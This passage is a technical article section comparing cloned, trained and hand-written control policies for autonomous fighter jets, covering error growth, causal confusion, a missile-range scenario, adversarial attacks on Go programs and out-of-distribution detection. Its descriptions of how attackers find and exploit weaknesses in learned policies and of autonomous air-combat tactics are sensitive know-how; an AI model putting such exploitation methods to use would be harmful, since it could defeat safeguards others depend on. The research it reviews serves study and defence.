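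Pilots are harder to question because, as *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains, people need feedback from a machine to control it well. In the simplest form of DAgger, the expert's stick has no effect. If control switches between the expert and the policy, the expert may perceive the switching as a lag in the controls and fly differently. Pilots who sense that they have lost some authority tend to overcorrect. This can cause pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's attempts to steady the aircraft make it swing.

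A pilot could label a replay on the ground instead. But at ten decisions a second, one minute of flight needs 600 labels, and for each one the pilot would have to judge from a paused replay how far to move the stick. Recordings were supposed to capture this tacit knowledge without the pilot having to explain it. It is also dangerous to let a half-trained policy fly a real jet and make the mistakes it needs to learn from, so most of this work would have to be done in simulators.

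In Kelly and colleagues' alternative, the expert watches the policy, takes full control when it gets into trouble, brings the vehicle back to safety and returns control. Kelly and colleagues add only these recoveries to the training data. They tested this with a car weaving between obstacles, starting from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and adding up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, their policies left the road and hit obstacles less often than policies trained with DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, and they suspect that the drivers' labels got worse as the drivers had less control.

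They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognise danger and respond quickly. A dogfight near the ground is such a task. The X-62A's safety pilots could in principle supply recoveries, but only from situations bad enough to make them intervene. Sever and colleagues avoided the problem in their F-16 simulations by having a controller supply the corrections, which was possible because they knew the rotation rates that the aircraft should follow, but no controller can calculate when a pilot would abandon an attack.

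### When questions don't help, and when a different loss does

Even a perfectly patient pilot might not improve the worst case. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed number of distinct situations, S, and N recorded flights by an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. They proved that the extra cost of cloning is at most of the order of

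ST²/N,

and that no method can guarantee a better rate on every task, even if it can question the expert during N flights of its own. For the same expected loss, a flight twice as long needs four times as many recordings.

The difficulty comes from situations that none of the N flights reached. The learner has no data on what the expert would do there or what any action would lead to, and it can't query the expert about situations it hasn't reached. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because the worst case includes tasks in which a single mistake can't be corrected. In those tasks u is about T, so DAgger's formula also gives T²ε. Querying the pilot is still worthwhile when the pilot could recover from the clone's mistakes.

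The worst case improves if the learner knows how the aircraft responds. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the expert in recorded situations and, elsewhere, chooses actions that keep the learner's overall pattern of states close to the expert's. With known dynamics, this method reduces the factor from T² to T^1.5, which for 100 steps is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Spencer and colleagues also describe a broad class of problems in which a simulator can reduce the shift without asking the expert anything more. Fighter manufacturers have good simulators of their own aircraft, but the dynamics of a dogfight include the opponent's choices, which manufacturers know much less well.

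Foster and colleagues (2024) changed the way training measures mistakes. As Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, they showed that with the right loss, a longer flight may do no harm at all. The policy gives a probability for each possible action, and the loss is

−log π(a|s),

where a is the action the pilot took. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If it gave it 0.001, the loss is 6.9, so training heavily punishes a policy that nearly rules out what the pilot did.

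Adding these losses over a flight scores the flight as a whole, so training can limit δ, the chance that the clone departs from the pilot's choices anywhere in the flight, instead of the average error per step. The extra loss is then at most δT, a fraction δ of the worst possible total. A longer flight gives the clone more chances to make a mistake, but its recording also contains more examples of the same policy, and the two effects can cancel out. They would not cancel if every new phase of the flight needed a separate rule with its own examples.

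This result suits the top layer of a fighter's control system, where the choices are distinct, such as "fire", "hold fire" or "turn away", so a clone can make exactly the same choice as the pilot.

### Continuous controls and exponential growth

A stick has a continuous range of positions. If the pilot held it at 0.6 of its travel and the clone holds it at 0.6001, an exact comparison counts that as a mistake. Such small differences occur on almost every step, so ε is close to 1 and the bound T²ε is too loose to be useful, even though the clone is flying almost perfectly. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that both the original bound and Foster's result depend on matching the expert's actions exactly, which isn't feasible with continuous controls.

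"The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous" measures the size of a clone's errors and shows that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the flight, T. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, meaning that if two flights start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them eventually shrinks by a fixed proportion per step. In some such tasks, any smooth, consistent clone has an error in flight of at least about 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the recordings, until the error becomes large. If the system isn't stable without the expert's control, the factor can be 2ᵀ, whatever the learning method or type of policy.

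For example, if a deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step, after 50 steps it is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as large. At ten steps a second, a bank error of a tenth of a degree, too small to notice, would become nearly 12 degrees in five seconds.

It is surprising that this can happen in a stable system. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. Call them aircraft A and aircraft B, and let x be an error in a direction in which the pilot never strayed. With one choice of numbers for the construction, a clone that copies everything the recordings do show will find that the error on the next step is

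(1.4 + c)x in aircraft A, or (−0.9 + c)x in aircraft B,

where c is the strength of the clone's response to x. A's pilot would use c = −1.4 and B's pilot would use c = 0.9, and either would remove the error in one step. The clone has never seen x, so it can't tell which aircraft it is flying. The best compromise is c = −0.25, which multiplies the error by 1.15 in A and by −1.15 in B. The error grows 15 per cent a step either way.

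Both aircraft would settle if nobody touched the controls. But in aircraft A, the pilot's recorded inputs cancel a link between two motions that would otherwise damp x. The clone copies those inputs but not the pilot's response to x, so it removes the damping without replacing it.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't show that a fighter is one of them. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, whereas engineers with an accurate model could reject any policy that made the aircraft unstable. The F-16's flight control computer steadies the aircraft, which makes the task easier for a policy that commands only the stick.

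Even if the aircraft itself is stable, small differences can grow during a dogfight because the opponent reacts to each one. Tiny numerical changes reversed the outcomes of some of Lockheed's simulated fights.

### Disturbing the pilot on purpose

If the recordings lack recoveries, engineers can provoke some by having software add a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands but record the command without it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed this method in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. For example, if a pilot moves the stick to 0.60, the aircraft might receive 0.65 while the log keeps 0.60. The aircraft then banks a little too far, the pilot corrects it, and the correction becomes a training example.

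*DART* (2017) had already proposed noisy demonstrations, but it shapes the noise to match the learner's errors and so needs several rounds of data collection. Zhang and colleagues proved that plain noise, added in a single round, can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even in a system that isn't stable without control. Their proof requires that the expert can bring the system back after a disturbance, and that both the expert's behaviour and the dynamics are smooth. Some flights should also be recorded without noise, because disturbances can shift the average path away from the one the expert would normally fly.

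The method worked well on simulated running robots. On one of them, a humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Zhang and colleagues didn't try it on an aircraft.

A pilot would have to fly each manoeuvre repeatedly in a simulator that keeps nudging the controls. The nudges would need to be small, because Kelly and colleagues' warning about pilots who sense a loss of authority could apply here too. Recordings from ordinary training, such as those Search proposed collecting from F-16s, would contain no deliberate disturbances, although turbulence and the pilots' own slips might have some of the same effect. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the recorded states are spread widely enough and the expert's control is stabilising.

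Freitas and colleagues improved their aerobatic clones by discarding the worst flying, but this can also remove the recoveries a clone needs to learn from. Their most heavily filtered Half Cuban Eight clone would start the manoeuvre only within a narrow range of speeds, which may be a sign that they had discarded too much. A good compromise would be to keep the pilot's corrections and remove the errors that led to them, but someone would have to work out where each error ends and the correction begins.

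### Predicting several actions at once

With action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from each state, such as the next ten, rather than just one. The aircraft carries out the whole sequence before the policy receives a new state. This requires nothing new from pilots, because an ordinary continuous recording already contains the sequences needed for training.

Flying in chunks, which are fixed sequences of actions, helps because the policy responds to the aircraft's state less often. A flawed policy may amplify a deviation each time it responds to one. While the aircraft follows a fixed sequence, a stable system reduces the deviation without help. If a deviation shrinks by 20 per cent a step, only 11 per cent of it is left after ten steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error in flight is at most a constant multiple of the error on the recordings,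 however long the flight. The chunks can be fairly short, but the aircraft has to carry them out, because predicting ten actions and using only the first does not give the same protection.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, disagree about part of the explanation. They compared chunking with a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an older observation. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rates were:

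| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| One action from the latest observation | 68.9% |
| A chunk of actions | 89.2% |
| One action from an older observation | 94.0% |

The delayed policy makes a decision at every step, so making fewer decisions can't be what matters. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation is safer because the robot had less time to drift before it, so it looks more like the recordings. But delay doesn't fully explain the results. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the delayed policy succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time and the chunked one 75.2 per cent. They attribute the difference to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments.

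*Learning to Fly* paired actions with earlier states to allow for reaction time, which may have unintentionally provided some protection against drift.

Chunking offers a much weaker guarantee if deviations don't die out. Lazzati and colleagues calculated a worst case for smooth systems without assuming that they are stable. Over 100 steps, chunks of ten reduce the factor by which a deviation could grow from 2¹⁰⁰ to about 11¹⁰, which is far smaller but still about 26 billion.

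Whether a fighter is stable enough depends on what the policy commands. If it sends a heading and height to an autopilot, the autopilot removes small errors during the chunk, but if it commands a roll rate, an error in bank remains until something corrects it. The aircraft also can't react to new events during a chunk. At ten decisions a second, a chunk of ten lasts one second, long enough for a turning opponent to spoil a gun shot. The delay would matter little in a solo Split-S or a long approach beyond visual range.

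### Policies with randomness or memory

The 1.05ᵀ theorem applies only to smooth policies that respond to the present state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Richer policies can escape it. Suppose the clone that couldn't tell aircraft A from aircraft B chose at random on each step between the two pilots' responses, −1.4 and 0.9. Half the time it would pick the right one and remove the error, and half the time it would pick the wrong one and multiply the error by 2.3. After ten steps, the chance that any error remained would be about one in a thousand, but that error would be more than 4,000 times its original size. This policy avoids steady error growth but occasionally produces a huge error, which may be worse for a jet flying close to its leader.

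Diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into an action through repeated refinement, are a practical form of this idea. Simchowitz and colleagues tried one on a system built to be hard to imitate. The diffusion policy strayed less than an ordinary clone, and less still when combined with chunking. But the system was stable, so leaving the controls alone eventually did better than any of the trained policies. The ordinary clone's error in use rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell, so engineers who checked only its error on the recordings would have thought the clone was improving.

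Richer policies don't require pilots to do anything differently, but they may need many more recordings. Lazzati and colleagues note that policies with access to the full history of observations usually perform very poorly in practice, and suspect this is because they need too much data. Spencer and colleagues warn that a policy that receives its previous actions as input may come to rely on them, as the *Aero-VPA* clones did.

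The experiments on deliberate disturbances, chunking and diffusion policies used robots and mathematical test systems, not fighter models. The closest evidence from a fighter comes from the F-16 simulations by Sever and colleagues. In those simulations, memory and varied training flights didn't keep the plain clone on course in the Split-S. Corrections greatly reduced its errors, although the first round made the chandelle slightly worse.

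## Situations missing from the recordings or the rules

A fighter can also meet a new situation without having made a mistake. The enemy may have a missile that nobody has seen in use, or battle damage may change how the aircraft responds to its controls. Such situations are a risk for hand-written logic and policies trained in simulation, as well as for policies that copy recorded pilots, because engineers can only write rules for or simulate situations that somebody has thought of.

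### What pilot recordings leave out

Pilots rarely fight real air battles. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) reports that the largest in decades took place on 7 May 2025, when about 110 Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought for an hour. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Shah and Patel it was the first big air contest of the modern era with weapons that strike beyond visual range. Recordings for a clone must therefore come almost entirely from training, where the enemy's missiles are usually imaginary and safety rules forbid some useful manoeuvres. A clone of Banger, the F-16 pilot who lost to Falco, would probably copy the safety habits that Falco exploited.

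A flight log also omits much of what the pilot was reacting to. It may contain the aircraft's speed and stick position, but not a smoke trail the pilot saw, a shout over the radio or a warning in the pre-flight briefing. Gorton and colleagues note that an earlier survey of learned military behaviour listed noisy and incomplete data among the main difficulties. Secrecy is likely to make the gaps worse. Radar settings and the output of warning receivers are sensitive, so an air force that declassifies a recording may have to delete the information that made the pilot turn.

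Crewed flights also can't exceed what the human body can withstand. At the same speed, an uncrewed jet built to pull 12 g would turn about a third faster than an F-16 pulling 9 g, but no pilot could demonstrate when such a turn is worth the loss of speed.

### Copying an effect instead of a cause

Suppose a pilot hears a warning over the radio and releases ten decoys, one after another. The log records the number of decoys left but not the radio call. A clone can predict nine of the ten releases with the rule "release a decoy if the count has just fallen", so it scores well when engineers test it on recordings. In flight, the count can't fall until the clone releases a decoy, so the clone never releases any.

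de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, analysed failures of this type, in which a clone responds to something that accompanied the expert's action instead of to its cause. Their illustration is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that receives images of the whole windscreen and dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. If engineers cover the dashboard in the images, the clone has to learn from the road, and it drives well. More information can therefore make a clone worse.

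They tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in several simple simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, the clone with the extra information predicted held-out recordings better but scored lower when it played. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a clone that received the car's recent path matched the recorded driving more closely than one that didn't. However, it drove only a little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The *Aero-VPA* clones that repeated their previous command had the same fault.

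A false correlation learned from the recordings can also stop holding when conditions change. If Dantas's pop-up attack clone did learn to pull up at particular coordinates, that behaviour would be useless or misleading over any other landscape.

Recordings alone can't in general separate the causes of an expert's actions from things that merely accompany them, so de Haan and colleagues used experiments. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, or about 69 billion for the 36 numbers in Search's simulator, which is too many to train a separate policy for each. They trained one network with random sets of inputs switched off, so that it learned to act on whichever inputs remained. Then they either let it act using different sets and compared the rewards, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where its actions varied most between sets. The second method needed far fewer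 expert answers than DAgger.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids experiments by concentrating on one known source of error, the previous action. It reports results from training on recordings alone, with no practice in the environment. But none of these remedies would fix the clone with the decoys, because they choose among its inputs, which don't include the radio call.

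### Gaps in hand-written logic

A behaviour tree's default branch can be dangerous when an enemy launches an infrared missile. The tree relies on a receiver that detects radar, but an infrared missile emits no radar signal, so the check for an incoming missile would fail. With no target in range, the aircraft would default to flying its patrol route until the missile arrived. The designers could choose a more cautious default, such as turning back towards friendly aircraft, but then the aircraft would also turn back whenever nothing was happening.

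Scotty Black, a US Marine Corps officer, built software agents for wargames at the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), he warns that rule-based agents may act inappropriately or fail to respond to new threats and tactics unless an expert rewrites the rules. His warning comes from a review of methods rather than a test, but it follows from the fact that the rules don't change with experience.

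Rules that make sense separately can also conflict. The example tree turns the aircraft away from an incoming missile. If two missiles approach from opposite sides, turning away from one points the aircraft towards the other, and the tree may then reverse the turn. Black describes several ways for software to choose between rules when more than one applies, such as preferring the most specific rule or the one that uses the newest information. Engineers still have to check how the rules work in combination, and a list of 50 rules contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Northrop's program did escape two missiles at once in simulation, so engineers can write rules for this case if they anticipate it.

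Even a correct rule can go out of date. Search simulated an F-16 that had to reach a safe area without satellite navigation while staying out of range of enemy missile sites. A standard route-planning algorithm plotted the path from a list of the enemy's positions, and a conventional autopilot followed it. The aircraft succeeded reliably when the list was correct but only some of the time when the list was outdated, because its sensors did not always find the sites that had moved.

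The best argument for written logic here is that some rules express physics, which doesn't go out of date. Burgin's pull-up formula, ω = aₙ/V, holds at 12 g as well as at 5 g, even though no one has recorded a fighter pilot in a sustained 12 g turn. Similarly, a missile that stays at a constant bearing from the aircraft while its distance shrinks is on a collision course with it, whoever built the missile. A neural network that learned such a relation from examples may reproduce it accurately only near those examples. However, the constant-bearing rule works only if the aircraft's sensors can find and track the missile.

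### An enemy missile with a longer reach

In the battle of May 2025, a Chinese-built J-10C flown by Pakistan shot down at least one Indian Rafale with a PL-15 missile. Indian officials told Shah and Patel that the Rafale pilots thought they were out of range because they believed the missile could reach only about 150 kilometres. Pakistani officials said it was fired from about 200 kilometres away, and Indian officials said it was fired from even farther. The J-10Cs could leave their radars off because a surveillance aircraft behind them sent them the positions of other aircraft.

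India has not acknowledged the loss of a Rafale, and the missile's range may not be the whole explanation. The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes a 2026 assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that puts the range of the PL-15's export version at 190 kilometres. The institute also said it was unclear which missiles the Rafales carried and whether their orders allowed them to shoot. The basic error is still a good test of autonomous software because it involves a single wrong fact.

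A simplified version shows how little time that fact leaves. Suppose an uncrewed jet flies at 250 metres a second towards an enemy who fires from 200 kilometres away. The missile averages 1,000 metres a second and can fly for 200 seconds. If the jet turns round, the missile gains on it at only 750 metres a second, so the jet escapes if

s > 750t,

where s is the missile's distance in metres and t is the flying time it has left in seconds. If the jet flies on, the distance shrinks by 1,250 metres a second (ignoring the time the jet would need to turn):

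| Time after launch | Distance to missile | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 km | The enemy fires |
| 100 s | 75 km | Last chance to outrun the missile |
| 148 s | 15 km | The missile turns on its radar, and the jet's receiver detects it |
| 160 s | 0 km | Impact |

Suppose all three kinds of policy come from people who believed that enemy missiles could fly for only 120 seconds. Such a missile has a reach of 150 kilometres against a jet flying straight at it.

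The hand-written rules contain a threat table and an instruction to turn away within 150 kilometres of an enemy fighter. If the enemy fighter stays where it is, the jet won't come within that range until 200 seconds after the missile is launched, but the missile would hit it at 160 seconds. The missile branch of the tree starts at 148 seconds, which is far too late to outrun the missile, so the jet has to rely on decoys and a hard turn.

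The pilots in the recordings flew on calmly at 200 kilometres because nothing they trained against could reach them there, and a good clone does the same. The enemy's missile now has a longer range, but the missile isn't among the clone's inputs. A distance of 200 kilometres may be common in its data, so the clone isn't extrapolating badly. When the warning comes, it copies evasions that worked against missiles with less flying time left.

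A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator where no missile can reach beyond 150 kilometres gets no penalty for flying just outside that range. If being close to the enemy earns a reward, training will push the policy right up to the limit, perhaps closer than a cautious pilot would go. Domain randomisation helps only if the engineers include longer-range missiles, and the result then depends on how often those missiles appear. Suppose patrolling at 200 kilometres earns 1 point and being hit loses 20. If 2 per cent of practice flights contain a long-range missile that always hits, patrolling there loses 0.4 points on average, which is less than the point it earns, so the policy goes in. At 10 per cent the average loss is 2 points, and the policy learns to stay away. The engineers' choice of frequency is therefore an implicit guess about the enemy's weapons.

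None of the three policies escapes the first shot, and neither did the Rafale's pilot. They differ in how quickly engineers can correct them. In the written logic, an engineer can change 120 seconds to 200 in one line, and the escape formula is immediately correct for the new missile. The engineer can also see that the jet must now stay 250 kilometres from every enemy that might carry it. The learned policy needs a new simulator setting and more training. The clone needs new recordings, so pilots must first work out how to fight the missile and then demonstrate it many times. India's chief of defence staff told Reuters that his pilots changed tactics quickly after the first losses, but a clone of those pilots would have kept using the old tactics.

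### A drone in unfamiliar scenery

A learned policy is more likely to cope with changes in the world that leave the right action the same. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, tested this with a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone. A human pilot flew it towards targets in a wood in different seasons, and several types of network learned to reproduce the flights from the camera images. The team then put a red camping chair about 10 metres from the drone, first in the wood and then in new places. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the middle of its view for 10 seconds.

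The researchers' own design was the liquid network, the type that MIT and the Air Force prepared for the X-62A. Each unit in such a network has an internal value x that changes according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where f depends on the current input and τ and A are fixed after training. The unit's response time is therefore 1/(1/τ + f). With τ at 1 second, it reacts over 1 second when f is 0 and over a fifth of a second when f is 4, so the input changes how fast the network responds. One version solves the equation step by step, and a faster version uses an approximate formula for the solution.

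The results below compare these with an LSTM, the type of network used in several of the fighter clones. Each scenery figure comes from 40 flights and each distance figure from 10.

| Network | Training wood | Lawn with buildings | Patio with other chairs | 20 m away | 30 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Liquid, step by step | 100% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 50% | 10% |
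| Liquid, formula | 85% | 90% | 67.5% | 90% | 20% |

The formula version did much better than the LSTM everywhere except in the wood, where they were about equal. Chahine and colleagues go too far when they call this level of robustness exclusive to liquid networks, because the step-by-step version did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, told MIT News that the performance was remarkable but that other experiments needed to confirm it. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025) have since trained liquid networks in a simulator and used them on a real quadrotor. This result supports the method, but it comes from the same group.

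The drone had to fly to a chair, and a lawn behind the chair didn't change how to do that, so a policy that learned to ignore the background could succeed. The same skill would help a fighter whose infrared camera had to follow a jet against unfamiliar terrain. It would not help with the long-range missile, because there the scene looks the same but the right action is different. Even the best drone policy failed in eight of ten flights when it started three times as far away as in training.

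### Enemies who search for weaknesses

A striking example of learned policies failing in unfamiliar situations comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a program trained mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat this second program. It won against KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late.

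An earlier version of the attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The rule worked, but when they trained a new attacker against the protected program, the attacker discovered the ring attack.

KataGo had played an enormous number of games without learning to handle the ring because such rings almost never occur in normal play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, points out that the attacker produced them consistently. Suppose a fighter's policy has a weakness that appears by chance in one fight in 10,000. In 500 fights against enemies who know nothing about it, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the weakness matters even once. An enemy who has found it can bring it about in every fight. With pᵢ as the chance of situation i and Lᵢ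 as the loss there, chance novelty costs an average of

Σ pᵢLᵢ,

while a searching enemy tries to make the loss as close as possible to the largest Lᵢ that the enemy can bring about. A long run of good results against ordinary opponents shows that the average is low but says little about the maximum.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) removes some of a trained program's available moves in card games, and compares the harm when an attacker chooses which moves to remove with the harm when they are removed at random. The attacker did 2.2 times as much harm in a version with 50 possible situations and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. An air battle has vastly more situations, but two sizes of one card game are too little evidence to predict how the ratio would grow.

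*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker a little more, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had, and it won 92 per cent of games. For the second, they put a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A newly trained attacker still beat the final program in 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing. For the third, they built a program around a different kind of neural network, which also lost to the ring attack.

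The defences made some attacks harder, especially when the program had more computing time per move. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would find easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore what a different opponent might do. Heron trained Falco against 102 varied opponents, which should help, although training against nine rounds of purpose-built attackers was not enough in Go.

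An air force would find such an attack harder to build. The Go attackers could practise without limit against an exact copy of the program and see what move it would choose in any position. An enemy would have to capture a jet's software or imitate it from observed flights, and then steer a fast and uncertain fight into a situation where the attack works. But Wang and colleagues' attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer. Enemy pilots might also be able to use a trick that a computer had found.

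An enemy can also search for weaknesses in written rules. If it knew that the example tree makes the jet stop guiding its own missile when an incoming one is 15 seconds away, it could time cheap missiles to make the jet waste its expensive ones. Engineers could change the threshold once they noticed, but the enemy could then search for the new one.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers can't foresee every situation, they can at least try to have the aircraft recognise when it is in an unfamiliar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends such detection because designers can't anticipate every event in an open world. The simplest detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. For one quantity x with a training average of μ and a typical spread of σ, the score is

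z = ((x − μ)/σ)².

If opponents in the recordings closed at an average of 400 metres a second with a spread of 100, an opponent closing at 900 scores 25, and the detector raises an alarm. In the missile example, the relevant input is the distance to the enemy fighter. If that distance averaged 180 kilometres in the recordings with a spread of 60, then 200 kilometres scores 0.1, and the detector would raise no alarm while the missile was on its way.

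Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors for image classifiers have a related flaw that better tuning can't fix. These detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain, or whether its internal description of the image is unusual, rather than whether the image is of a new kind. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aircraft, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so its descriptions of the two were similar. A distance detector using those descriptions scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fighter's policy could likewise miss any difference that didn't matter during its training.

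In control problems, detectors can also check how the aircraft responds to each action. A model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and a large error suggests that something has changed, such as a damaged wing. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a policy trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated spacecraft. Several were very good at detecting corrupted sensor readings and abrupt changes in conditions, but delayed readings and changes whose effect depended on the policy's own actions were difficult to detect. Both matter in a fighter, where a radar track may arrive late and a damaged control surface may cause trouble only when the policy uses it.

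Detectors also need examples, and air forces, like robotics researchers, have few recorded failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents a failure detector for robot arms trained by imitation. The detector learns only from successful runs and catches failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods. However, a robot arm's failures look different from success early on, while the jet in the missile example flies exactly like a successful one for 148 seconds.

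*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) offers a guaranteed rate of detecting unfamiliar events. The guarantee is useful only if the false-alarm rate is also low, since a detector that sounded constantly would catch every event. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 means 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce them by adding up small deviations and sounding the alarm only when the total reaches a limit, a method Mittag and colleagues tested. If each check adds 0.2 and the limit is 5, the alarm takes 25 checks, or 2.5 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a slowly failing sensor but too long for a missile 5 seconds away.

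After an alarm, the aircraft still needs a way to respond. A driverless car can often stop at the side of the road, but a jet in a fight has no equally safe option. It can request help from the pilot directing it, if the radio link is working and the pilot has time to answer, or it can leave, which may abandon a crewed aircraft that was relying on it. Some unfamiliar situations also aren't dangerous. The best liquid network reached the chair in nine out of ten flights over a lawn it hadn't been trained on, so a detector that ended every flight there would have caused more failures than it prevented. An enemy who learned what triggers the alarm could also set it off on purpose.

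## Tests that set written and learned behaviour side by side

Very few experiments have tested written and learned policies on the same task. The AlphaDogfight Trials ranked teams, some of which mixed methods, so the rankings aren't a comparison of the methods. The most careful comparison took place in the Netherlands, where fighter pilots flew against written and machine-generated opponents without knowing which was which.

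### The Dutch trial

In *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Toubman (2020) started from four behaviour models that professionals had written for training simulations. Each model was a state machine that controlled a team of four aircraft fighting beyond visual range. The models differed mainly in the aircraft's starting formation.

Toubman then used dynamic scripting to generate a counterpart to each one. This method assembles scripts from a set of weighted rules, choosing rules with higher weights more often. After each simulated fight, it adjusts the weights according to the result, but it does not create new rules.

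To build the stock, Toubman split the professionals' state machines into states and added slightly altered variants, such as one with a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction. The aircraft fought 40 encounters against a scripted team, then 40 more after that team changed its formation. The reward was 1 for a win and 0 for any other result. At the end, Toubman kept the version of each state, original or variant, with the highest weight.

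The generated models in the trial kept the structure of the professionals' own logic, and learning was used only to choose between versions of each part. No part of the models imitated recorded pilots. The result therefore doesn't extend to models that do, or to neural networks trained by trial and error.

The form of the logic also affected how the aircraft behaved. In early tests, Toubman had dynamic scripting produce plain lists of rules. An aircraft that was attacking one opponent while under attack from another would switch back and forth between attacking and defending. Toubman thought this might work well in automated fights but was too unlike human behaviour for pilots to train against, and changed the algorithm to produce state machines instead.

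Sixteen serving F-16 pilots and one former pilot flew against the eight models in teams of four, in a simulator with linked cockpits. Five weapons instructors, who also didn't know which models were which, then rated the opponents' behaviour in recordings of 16 fights. They scored each of nine items from 1 to 5.

### What "equivalent" means

An ordinary significance test begins by assuming that two averages are the same and looks for evidence against that. Failing to find any is weak evidence that they match, because a small or noisy experiment often finds nothing. Equivalence testing reverses the assumption. It begins by supposing that the averages differ by at least some margin δ,

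|μ(written) − μ(generated)| ≥ δ,

and the researcher may call them equivalent only if the data rule this out. In practice, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −δ and +δ.

| What the opponents did | Written | Generated | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the pilots change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | 0.80 | Equivalent |
| Made the pilots change how they took shots | 2.07 | 2.33 | 0.94 | Equivalent |
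| Came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | 1.00 | Different |
| Threatened the pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.80 | Undecided |
| Responded to the pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | 0.59 | Equivalent |
| Responded to the reach of the pilots' weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.73 | Different |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | 0.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.68 | Equivalent |
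| Tested the pilots' tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | 0.60 | Equivalent |

For intelligent behaviour, the interval for the written score minus the generated one ran from −0.45 to 0.25, inside the equivalence limits of ±0.68. For threatening the pilots as they fired, it ran from −0.87 to −0.03, past the limit of −0.80, so Toubman couldn't call the models equivalent. An ordinary test didn't find a significant difference on that item either, so the result was inconclusive.

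The margins are generous, since a δ of 0.94 on a scale that spans only four points lets quite different behaviour count as equivalent. Toubman calculated the margins from the spread of the ratings, so items with more varied ratings got wider margins. It would have been more convincing to ask instructors beforehand how large a difference would matter in training. There were also only five instructors, and they agreed only moderately (0.65, where 1 is perfect consistency).

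The generated opponents scored higher on both rating items that differed, which Toubman took as a sign that they were more challenging. The ratings don't show whether they won more often. One instructor found some of their manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they gave no obvious tactical advantage. The crews in Lockheed's missile-evasion flights were similarly puzzled by the pushed left turn.

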